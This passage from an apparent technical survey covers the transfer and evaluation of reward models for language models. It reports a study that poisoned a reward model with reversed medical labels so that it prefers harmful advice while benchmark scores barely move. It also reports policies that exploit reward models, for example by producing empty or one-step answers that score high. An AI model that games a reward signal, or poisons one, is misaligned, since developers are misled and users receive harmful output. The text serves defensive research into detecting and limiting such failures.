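Random samples are poor at finding rare failures. If a reward model makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of pairs, a sample of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of containing none of them. An average sample will contain two, which change the measured accuracy by one point, far less than the margin of error. If the sample contains none, the developer can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1.5%. Rare mistakes matter because a policy trained on the reward model's scores can learn to produce the misjudged responses often.

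Targeted probes test for such mistakes directly and can reveal ones that an average score hides. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a strong reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on 1,000 pairs of medical answers with the labels reversed, so that plausible but harmful advice counted as better. Its score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to 78.5%, still above that of an unmodified Qwen-based reward model. But on 799 pairs that set harmful advice against sound advice, it scored the harmful advice higher 87.6% of the time, up from zero before this training. For legal pairs the figure was 97%, although the training included no legal examples.

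Even on the benchmark's safety section, the score fell only from 96.3% to 85.3%, which was a mild warning. To detect a failure, a probe has to use test cases that resemble it.

That was deliberate sabotage, but Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labeled as better. The resulting reward model preferred harmful advice in 22% of medical test pairs and 13% of legal ones. A developer who fine-tunes a reward model on a small set of target-domain labels about tone could cause similar damage without noticing.

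To test whether a reward model uses length as a shortcut, a developer can pair long wrong answers with short correct ones. The test should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better, to detect a fix that penalizes length too much. Fifty pairs of each kind are enough to expose a large problem, since a failure rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The developer should report these results separately, because deliberately difficult pairs don't measure overall accuracy.

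Probes test only for failures that someone has thought of. To look for others, a developer could run a search like the one in *UNMASK* on the reward model's choices between unlabeled responses from the target domain. The search would list the surface features that best predict those choices, and people who know the domain could then judge which features have nothing to do with a good answer.

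## Training a language model on a transferred reward

Optimizing against a reward model exposes rare scoring errors that a random test misses. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers to legal questions cite an invented case, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. Best-of-n sampling returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of the n samples cites an invented case, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

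| Samples per prompt | Chance that the selected answer cites an invented case |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

The flaw hardly changes accuracy on random pairs, because only about 2% of them pair a flawed answer with a sound one. If the reward model gets all of those wrong and ranks 75% of the other pairs correctly, its overall accuracy is 73.5%. A test that selects from only a few answers would probably miss the flaw too. Picking the best of four, as Le and colleagues did to check ANCHOR, returns an invented case only 4% of the time.

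Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes how often the policy writes each response. The policy that maximizes the usual objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If answers with invented cases score 1 and all others score 0, a β of 0.2 raises the share of flawed answers from 1% to 60%. A β of 0.1 raises it to 99.6%.

Developers who transfer a reward model are especially exposed to this because they have few preference labels from the target domain that could reveal the flaw before training, and training moves the policy's responses away from any pairs they tested.

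### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score improved, but the true score (from the 6-billion-parameter model) rose at first and then fell, a decline called overoptimization.

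They fitted the true score R with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

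Training the policy directly on preferences doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that have no separate reward model and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits their win rates. Correcting for response length didn't stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

### How much optimization the labels support

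Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a policy's average improvement over its starting point is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

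K is the KL divergence from the starting policy and M is the number of labeled comparisons. The constant p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and it represents how well labels carry over between prompts. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further increases the risk of overoptimization without raising this limit.

To test how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They recorded the highest true score each proxy reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A curve based on √M explained only 80.3%. Extra labels therefore raise the peak very slowly.

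For a transferred reward model, p may matter more than M. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 if p is 1 and 6.4 if p is one in a thousand. The smaller p halves the distance the policy can usefully move from its starting point and lowers the maximum improvement by about 30%. A developer who relies on source labels should therefore optimize less than one with the same number of target labels. However, nobody seems to have measured p for a real transfer. The theory also assumes that the labels reflect the right standard. Under concept shift they don't, and the policy may start getting worse as soon as optimization begins.

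### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model needs accuracy to limit overoptimization, but it also needs enough reward variance, which is the variance of its scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely at the expense of low-scoring ones, so it makes little progress when all the likely responses score about the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be nearly useless for reinforcement learning if its reward variance is too low.

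Suppose three responses are equally likely, and A is better than B, which is better than C. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the right order but with a variance of only 0.00007. Another scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. It ranks B and C wrongly, but its variance is 0.127 and it moves the policy toward A much faster. The first model would be ideal for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

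Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum training time for a given improvement grows as the cube root of 1/variance, where the variance is that of the reward scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. Variances are comparable only when the scores share a scale, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred without separating the responses any better. They therefore normalized the scores in their experiments.

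The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Its five proxies were trained on different mixtures of pairs containing the policy's own responses and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The experiment also included an artificial reward model, which moved the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table omits one of the five proxies.

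| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy, no prompts with the policy's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Proxy, 50% of prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 75% of prompts | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
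| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the policy's true score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy worked better than the true reward. This advantage was temporary because the true score leveled off sooner with proxies and could fall in longer runs.

After one epoch, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the squeezed reward, which developers would not build deliberately. The comparison also covers only a few reward models.

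Low reward variance is a plausible problem in transfer, because a reward model that has never learned to separate good Korean answers from bad ones may score them all alike. A developer can check this without labels by scoring several of the policy's responses to each target prompt and seeing how much the scores differ. The variance also depends on the policy. If the policy writes nearly the same response every time, as the models trained on pseudo-labeled news summaries did, any reward model has little to distinguish. Variance might also help explain why foreign-language reward models beat more accurate native ones in reinforcement learning, though nobody has tested this.

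High variance is not enough either. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, and the one with the highest variance had the lowest RewardBench score. Policies trained on it made the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in the true reward.

### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Good results in best-of-n don't guarantee good results in reinforcement learning. The unsupervised process reward model from Gadetsky and colleagues tied with a version trained on human step labels at picking the best of eight solutions. When they used the two as rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the label-trained version collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Training with the unsupervised one ran for all 532 iterations with no sign of reward exploitation.

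With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, training failed under both rewards, after about 30 and 100 iterations. Under the label-trained reward, the policy produced empty or nearly empty responses, which received high scores. Under the unsupervised reward, it wrote one correct opening step and stopped. The training method scores a response roughly by its weakest step, so a single safe step can outscore a complete solution.

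Gadetsky and colleagues looked for the cause by training a third reward model in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels from the unsupervised one. The policy stopped giving empty responses and instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. The kind of failure therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training procedure. These experiments were all in mathematics, where an empty answer is easy to notice, but a legal answer that exploits the reward model could look normal.

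### Adapting the reward model as the policy changes

Wu and Choudhury tried using DIAL to keep a reward model accurate during reinforcement learning. The labeled responses serve as the source domain and the policy's latest responses as the unlabeled target. After training an initial reward model on the labeled pairs, they repeated three steps:

1. Train the policy for one epoch with PPO.
2. Sample one new response from it for each training prompt.
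3. Adapt the reward model with DIAL, using the original labels and the new responses.

They ran this for 20 epochs with an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b policy. The 227 prompts came from XSTest, which tests whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the policy correctly complied or refused, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they trained another policy with a fixed reward model for the same number of PPO steps.

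Over three random seeds, the policy with DIAL improved faster and did better on held-out prompts, but Wu and Choudhury report these results only as curves. The DIAL version also had more reward-model training than the fixed version, and a learning rate that halved every five epochs. They say the same schedule didn't help the fixed version, but they didn't test a reward model with the same extra training and no critic. The benefit may therefore come partly from the extra training on the source labels.

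The experiment shows that the procedure can work for a small policy on one simple decision. It provides almost no evidence about long answers, larger policies or a policy that has already found a way to exploit the reward model.

Matching the two sets of responses also becomes harder to justify as the policy improves. Half of the responses in the labeled pairs are preferred, but a growing share of the policy's responses are good. An exact match would then force errors, as it would between any two domains with different shares of good responses.

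Nor can this adaptation correct an error in the source standard, since all the preference labels still come from the source.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The KL penalty is the most common defense. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

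The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward models' scores, so it offers some protection even when every available reward model shares the same source error. But it limits good changes as well as bad ones, and a rare flaw can become common with little KL divergence. A policy that always cites an invented case, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only log 100 ≈ 4.6 from one that does so 1% of the time. Best-of-256 sampling produces about the same divergence. In the process-reward experiment, training runs collapsed despite a small KL penalty, including some that also checked final answers on 10% of the data.

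The penalty also doesn't correct faults that are already common in the starting policy. If that policy was trained on text from the same forum as the reward model, keeping the new policy close to it preserves the forum's style.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that exploiting a single model isn't enough for a response to be chosen. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built ensembles of five reward models that either had separate pretraining runs or differed only in the random seed for reward training. When they used best-of-n to select summaries, the average win rate was 85.3% with single reward models, 87.3% with ensembles that shared pretraining, and 90% with ensembles pretrained separately.

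The ensembles still failed when all members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's chat answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. Every member had learned to reward these features, so averaging didn't remove them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If each of J models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error of their average has variance

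σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

If the models' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and averaging a hundred reduces it by only 49.5%. If all the models make the same error, ρ is 1 and averaging does not reduce the variance. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

Five judges also chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Averaging their scores picked a correct solution 10.0% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than the judges achieved individually. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly did better than the plain average. The solutions came from a very weak language model, so these figures may not hold for stronger ones.

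In transfer, ensembles have the same limit as RAVEN's teachers, because members trained on the same source labels share the errors in those labels. Members trained on different source domains might make more varied mistakes, but neither of these studies tested that.

### Disagreement as a warning

A developer could also use an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, for example by lowering the reward when its members disagree. This works for errors that only some members make. But suppose five reward models all give a confident legal answer a score of 2. Its true quality may be 2, or it may be 0 and all five models may overrate it. The models agree exactly in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores can't distinguish such cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

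Uncertainty estimates that measure distance from the training data could flag unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this kind of method because ensembles tend to be overconfident far from their training data. In a new language or subject, though, nearly every response may be flagged. The estimates would also miss responses that resemble the training data, even if every model in the ensemble learned to misjudge them from the source labels.

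### Labeling what the policy actually writes

Collecting new labels from the target audience is the only one of these defenses that can correct an error shared by every source-trained model. The labels work best on the policy's own responses. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0% and the reward variance doubled when the policy's responses replaced all of the dataset's. Accuracy on the dataset's responses fell by 13 points, but keeping a quarter of the original prompts and pairs avoided most of that loss. The labels in this experiment came from the true reward, so labels from real annotators might help less.

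A developer who can collect only a few labels should use some of them on responses that the reward model has selected. In the example with invented cases, ten random answers have about a 10% chance of including a flawed one, while ten answers selected by best-of-64 have a 99.8% chance. A lawyer who looks up the citations in the selected answers would find the problem within an afternoon. During reinforcement learning, the developer can repeat this check at intervals by having readers compare the policy's new answers with its earlier ones. If readers no longer prefer the new answers, the developer should stop training, even if the reward is still rising.
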